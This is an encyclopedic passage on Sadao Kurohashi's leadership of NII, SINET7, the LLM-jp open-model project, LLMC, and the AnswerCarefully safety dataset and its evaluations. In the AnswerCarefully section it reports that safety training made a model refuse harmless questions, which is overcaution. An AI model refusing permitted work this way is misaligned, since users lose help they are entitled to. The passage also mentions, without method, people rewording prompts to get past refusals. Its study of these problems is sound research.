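The centre for trust and digital identity develops ways for researchers and students to prove who they are when they use online academic services. This matters for research data because a university may want to share a confidential dataset only with a particular team elsewhere.

SINET7 is the largest network project to reach the planning stage under Kurohashi. NII asked suppliers for information about equipment for it in a 2026 procurement notice, *政府調達令和8年6月1日*. The network is to open in April 2028 with lines of 800 gigabits per second nationwide, twice the main speed of SINET6. NII wants to be able to double the speed again before SINET7 closes in March 2034.

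A government rule has also increased the need for these services. Since fiscal 2025, researchers with public funding have had to make the resulting papers and supporting data freely available immediately. Universities can use NII's services to follow the rule. In the 2026 greeting, Kurohashi expected the rule to take full effect only that year, because papers appear some time after a project begins.

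Kurohashi has made both a moral and a practical case for open science. In his April 2024 foreword to the annual report, he argued that twentieth-century science and industry had put too much emphasis on competition and that complex problems called for "co-creation" (協創, *kyōsō*), which sounds the same in Japanese as the word for competition (競争). He wanted researchers in every field to have easy access to papers, data and computing so they could start projects with people in other fields.

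A common objection to sharing data is that researchers gain little from preparing it for others. In his foreword to the 2025 guide, Kurohashi acknowledged the debate about incentives but thought it more important for researchers to feel a stronger duty to society. He conceded that this might be idealistic. LLMC's 172-billion-parameter model had drafted the foreword from his notes of about 400 characters, and he had edited it lightly. A year later he wrote that attitudes to sharing still differed between fields, but that the government rule and AI that could collect and use open data would speed up sharing.

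NII has continued to build up the data platform and has begun to build the AI models, but it has not announced a service that combines them into the knowledge platform Kurohashi proposed in 2023. He did not use the term "knowledge platform" in his forewords of 2024, 2025 or 2026, and NII's 2026 summary lists no service by that name. CiNii Research comes closest, since it searches several kinds of material across all fields, but it opened in April 2021 and is mainly for finding sources.

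By April 2026 he had turned to the effect of AI on research itself. In that year's greeting he noted that AI could already help to plan experiments, write code, analyse results and draft papers. He thought that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity of its own will soon, but that people could well cause a very serious incident by misusing a powerful system. In response, he gave NII the tasks of researching the technology behind trustworthy AI and working on the rules and institutions for sharing academic data.

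## Leading the LLM-jp project and its research centre

On 14 March 2023, about two weeks before taking over NII, Kurohashi spoke on an emergency panel at the annual conference of the Association for Natural Language Processing. The panel discussed whether ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, meant the end of NLP. *LLM-jp* (Kurohashi, 2024), the slides of a later lecture, reproduces what he showed that day. He expected the old NLP to end and a new one to begin, though he wondered whether people would still call it NLP. Among the old tasks he listed morphological analysis, parsing and the recovery of omitted words, which his own group had worked on for three decades. He saw no point in disparaging ChatGPT and proposed that everyone build an open LLM together.

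### From study group to research centre

About 30 NLP researchers met in May 2023 to study LLMs. The group became LLM-jp. NII organises it, and anyone who agrees with its aims can join.

*LLM-jp* (2024), a joint paper on the project's first year, gave the members' reasons for building their own models. A few organisations controlled most of the computing power and no longer published how they made their strongest models. Only 0.11% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 was Japanese, so the model handled Japanese less well than English. The members also feared that English-centred models would overshadow Japanese culture, and that Japan's intellectual assets could flow abroad if the country relied entirely on foreign models.

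Nobody in LLM-jp's model-building group had solid experience of training a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten linked machines. The group used mdx, a cloud computing system that Japanese universities and research institutes run together, and planned to train on 128 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. But the network between the machines kept losing data, and the group could not fix it in time, so it used only 96. Training stopped several times and took 26 days when it could have taken 21. LLM-jp released the 13-billion-parameter model on 20 October 2023.

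An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. LLM-jp adapted its tokenizer from a project on the Fugaku supercomputer. The method first divides Japanese text into words using a dictionary from JUMAN, part of the earlier Kyoto work. This keeps long, meaningless strings that are common on websites from becoming tokens.

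NII set up LLMC on 1 April 2024 to carry out an education ministry project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI. According to NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024), Kurohashi became the centre's director, with Akiko Aizawa and Koichi Takeda as deputies. Kurohashi still heads both NII and LLMC, and Takeda was still deputy director of LLMC in November 2026.

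In a September 2024 interview with *NII Today*, Kurohashi described LLMC as a five-year project with 700 million yen a year in funding, not counting computing. The government had provided 4 billion yen for computing from a supplementary budget.

LLMC and LLM-jp are distinct but overlap. In *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成」について*, his slides for a ministry committee on 22 May 2024, Kurohashi (2024) described LLMC as a centre of about 30 researchers that might keep some work closed, such as joint research with companies. LLM-jp was the fully open part, with more than 1,200 participants at the time. By April 2026 it had more than 2,700, according to LLMC's *生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. They include people who only follow the meetings and online discussions, so the total is a poor guide to how many build models.

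### Working groups

Nine working groups do the technical work. The first three dealt with corpora, model building, and tuning and evaluation. These correspond to the main stages of making an LLM: collecting text, training a base model that only predicts the next token, and then post-training, which turns it into a model that follows instructions. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* lists the groups and their leaders as of spring 2026:

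| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus construction | Daisuke Kawahara, Waseda University | Training text |
| Model building | Jun Suzuki, Tohoku University | Base models |
| Tuning and evaluation | Yusuke Miyao, University of Tokyo | Post-training and tests |
| Multimodal | Naoaki Okazaki, Institute of Science Tokyo | Models for images and text |
| Real-environment interaction | Tetsuya Ogata, Waseda University | Models for robots |
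| Dialogue | Ryuichiro Higashinaka, Nagoya University | Spoken Japanese dialogue |
| Academic domain | Akiko Aizawa, NII | Models for scholarly use |
| Safety | Satoshi Sekine, NII | Safety data and tests |
| Principle elucidation | Yohei Oseki, University of Tokyo | How LLMs work internally |

Kawahara, who built the case frames with Kurohashi, has led the corpus group since LLM-jp's early days. Kenjiro Taura of the University of Tokyo and Rio Yokota of the Institute of Science Tokyo contribute expertise in running many processors in parallel.

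### What "fully open" includes

In the May 2024 slides, Kurohashi divided LLMs into three kinds. A closed model, such as GPT-4, is available only through a website or a programming interface. Developers publish the parameters of an open model, such as Meta's Llama 2. For a fully open model, they also publish the training code, the training corpora and all the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The only fully open models Kurohashi knew of were small, English-language ones, the larger of which had 12 billion parameters. LLM-jp's policy is to publish its discussions and failures as well.

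Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when an ability or an error first appears, and they can search the corpora for the source of an answer. Kawahara's group has been developing a tool for this search. In one of Kurohashi's examples, the tool finds a Wikipedia passage about the folk belief that a giant catfish causes earthquakes, and shows that the passage entered training at step 28,955 of 61,000.

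Kurohashi told *NII Today* that such searches could help explain hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs produce. They could also lead readers to the newspaper article behind an answer, which might benefit copyright holders. However, the tool looks for passages that resemble the answer in wording or meaning, and resemblance does not prove that the model relied on them.

The policy has had exceptions. In September 2024 NII released a preview of its 172-billion-parameter model only to approved applicants, under a limited licence. LLM-jp's list of releases, *Models / Corpus / Tools*, still shows approval requirements and usage restrictions for some versions of that model. The 2026 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially.

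### The models

| Model | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-13B v1.0 | 20 October 2023 | 13 billion |
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | 30 April 2024 | 13 billion |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (preview) | 17 September 2024 | 172 billion |
| LLM-jp-3.1 | 2025 | 1.8 billion to 73 billion |
| LLM-jp-4 | From 3 April 2026 | 8.6 billion and 32 billion, later also 33 billion |
| LLM-jp-4.1 | 28 September 2026 | 8.6 billion, 32 billion and 33.2 billion |

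For version 2.0, the corpus group extracted and cleaned Japanese text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of using a noisier ready-made collection. LLM-jp-3.1 improved post-training. Its 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 6.30 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions, compared with 4.64 for its predecessor, according to LLMC's *Release of LLM-jp-3.1 Series Instruct4*. It also slightly outscored the previous series' 13-billion-parameter model (6.21).

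The 32-billion-parameter model in the LLM-jp-4 series is a "mixture of experts". It contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, but uses only eight at a time, so about 3.8 billion parameters are active. It therefore takes much less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters at once.

Kawahara's group once aimed for equal amounts of Japanese and English. The corpus for LLM-jp-4 contained about 700 billion Japanese tokens and 17.8 trillion English ones, so Japanese made up less than 4% of the text. The developers adjusted the proportions before training and used 10.5 trillion of the tokens, so the share of Japanese in the training data may have been higher.

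NII tested LLM-jp-4 on the Japanese and English versions of MT-Bench, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade the answers out of 10:

| Model | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 | 7.79 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 7.33 | 7.85 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 7.29 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 7.14 | 7.69 |

The lead in Japanese is clear, while the English scores are nearly level. On a broader set of 42 datasets, NII found the LLM-jp-4 models only comparable with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B in Japanese. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B in 2025, so the results show that LLM-jp had caught up with good small models of the previous year rather than with the best models of 2026.

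Okazaki's multimodal group built LLM-jp-4-VL, which handles images as well as text. According to a project report to ABCI, a national computing facility for AI, the beta version matched Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on Japanese tasks with about a tenth as much multimodal training. It did particularly well on questions about Japanese culture and common knowledge.

LLM-jp-4.1 is a version of LLM-jp-4 with improved post-training. LLMC's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026) reported better results than LLM-jp-4 models of the same size in mathematics, science and following instructions, but gave no comparison with other developers' models. The new models can also call outside programs, which makes them more useful for AI agents, and are less prone to adding unrequested information. The post-training used about 35 billion tokens, roughly three times as many as before, according to 日本時事新聞's *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開*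 (2026).

LLMC also published the post-training data. It is developing LLM-jp-4.2 and plans to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. As of late November 2026, LLM-jp's list of releases contained no text model newer than LLM-jp-4.1.

### Kurohashi's case for open and trustworthy AI

At the March 2023 panel, Kurohashi argued that Japan needed an open LLM trained on enough good Japanese text, for the sake of Japanese culture and economic security. In May 2024 he repeated to the ministry committee his concern about control by a few organisations, and said that OpenAI was "no longer open". He added that running foreign services on certified servers in Japan would not remove the economic security concern.

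His main argument for team science, in the same slides, was that a single Japanese company could build a model with about 10 billion parameters but would struggle to build one ten times larger or to make it safe enough. He therefore wanted universities and companies to do the common groundwork together, so that companies could then compete from a more advanced starting point.

By 25 November 2025, Kurohashi was presenting the project as an effort to build a "sovereign LLM ecosystem", a phrase from *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, his slides for LLMC's first symposium on open LLMs (Kurohashi, 2025). That sovereignty is only partial. LLM-jp trains its models from scratch, but the two models of April 2026 use designs from Meta and Alibaba. In another ABCI project under Kurohashi's name, researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2 to write the answers for a post-training dataset.

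On 2 September 2026 Kurohashi lectured at FIT, a Japanese conference on information science and technology. In the abstract of *生成AIの発展と社会変革*, Kurohashi (2026) traced the progress of generative AI from conversation to reasoning and agents that act on their own, and noted growing hopes that the technology would speed up science. He presented LLM-jp as team science by universities, industry and government, and as a step towards a sustainable and open AI society.

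LLMC held its second symposium on 5 November 2026. In the announcement, LLMC (2026) called transparency, reliability and safety a global issue as models become larger and more capable. Kurohashi was scheduled to give a 15-minute overview of LLMC and LLM-jp. The other speakers on the programme included researchers from two European open-model projects, EuroLLM and Switzerland's Apertus. When LLMC opened in April 2024, Kurohashi said he wanted to build international cooperation on open LLMs.

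Kurohashi told *NII Today* in September 2024 that training a model to refuse harmful questions, such as how to make a bomb, leads to a cat-and-mouse game in which people keep finding new wording that gets past the refusals. He also wanted to explore more general methods, such as having a model check its own training text and mark harmful passages for removal from later training.

Kurohashi has said little in public about catastrophic risk apart from the remarks in his April 2026 greeting. In the September 2024 interview, he argued for open, collective research by saying it would be undesirable if companies worked in secret and an AI that humans could not control suddenly appeared. He did not say how likely he thought this was.

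### AnswerCarefully and the safety group

Sekine's safety group found no Japanese dataset for making LLMs safer, so it created AnswerCarefully, a set of questions that need careful handling, each with a reference answer. The group took its risk categories from Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset that divides risks into 61 types. But people wrote the questions from scratch in Japanese, because prejudices, taboos and common crimes differ between countries.

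The first version, from April 2024, had 945 questions. The group used 762 of them to train LLM-jp-13B v2.0 and set aside 183 for testing. Three people rated each model's answers to 61 of the test questions on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two raters gave it 1 or 2, and as acceptable if at least two gave it 4 or 5.

| Post-training | Unsafe answers | Acceptable answers |
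|---|---|---|
| Without AnswerCarefully | 42 of 61 (68.9%) | 6 of 61 (9.8%) |
| With AnswerCarefully | 32 of 61 (52.5%) | 18 of 61 (29.5%) |
| With the same data repeated 16 times | 29 of 61 (47.5%) | 18 of 61 (29.5%) |

The data clearly helped, and the models did no worse on general tests of helpfulness. But nearly half the answers were still unsafe in the best case. Repeating the data made a difference of only three answers, which is too few to show much.

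Sekine told *NII Today* that after one safety-training experiment with about 200 examples, a model began to refuse harmless questions that it had previously answered. Miyao's group reduced the problem by changing the post-training, but had not solved it.

By June 2025 the dataset had grown to 1,800 questions. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test 12 Japanese LLMs and adds English translations so that researchers elsewhere can make versions for their own countries.

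Human rating is slow, so the group has also studied automatic judges. In slides of 26 November 2025, Sekine (2025) compared them using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a judge catches more unsafe answers and raises fewer false alarms. On AnswerCarefully, Google's general-purpose gemma-3-27b-it scored 0.812 and Alibaba's specialised Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.638. But on another Japanese test, WildGuardTestJP, the Google model scored 0.614 and Alibaba's 0.901. A model's safety score may therefore depend heavily on which judge the testers choose.

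The group is now working with other developers on a shared Japanese safety benchmark. Sekine (2025) argued that nobody could trust a benchmark from a single company or institute. More than 80 people had joined by November 2025, and they aimed to finish by spring 2027. Sekine (2025) said in an October 2025 talk that the benchmark would also cover agents, robots and attempts to get around safety training. LLMC paid for the first year, and Japan's AI Safety Institute was to take over the funding from fiscal 2026. The organisers planned to publish the training data but keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

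### The shortage of computing power

The main objection to LLMC is that a publicly funded project has far less computing power than the leading companies, so its models will always lag behind. Kurohashi's plan for 2024 combined 128 older GPUs on mdx, 200 newer ones on a university supercomputer for five months, and at least 520 from a commercial provider starting in August. NII's *Full-Scratch Learning of a Large Language Model with Approximately 172 billion Parameters* describes how the developers had to train the model first on Google's cloud and then on machines from the Japanese company Sakura Internet. NII called the result "GPT-3 level", comparing it to a model that was then four years old.

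Jun Suzuki answered the objection in the September 2024 issue of *NII Today*. He said LLMC's work was more like a public works project, meant to raise the standard of LLM technology across Japan, and that LLMC was not trying to make the world's best LLM. Because it had nothing to hide, he said, it could share its methods with anyone who asked. By July 2024 people had downloaded the first 13-billion-parameter model 27,866 times and its successor 3,911 times.

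This is a good answer if the aim is to train researchers and give companies a base to build on, but it works less well for studying how the most powerful models behave. Suzuki pointed out that some training problems appear only in large models, and the same may be true of risky behaviour. Researchers can examine everything about a fully open model of modest size, but their findings may not apply to a much larger closed one.

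Kurohashi's goals were also more ambitious than Suzuki's reply suggests. In May 2024 he wanted Japan to have AI research that could match the world's best. That September he hoped to complete a model with more than a trillion parameters in fiscal 2025, if the budget allowed. LLM-jp's list included no such model in late November 2026. The largest model that NII has announced for the LLM-jp-4 series would have 332 billion parameters and is due by March 2027.
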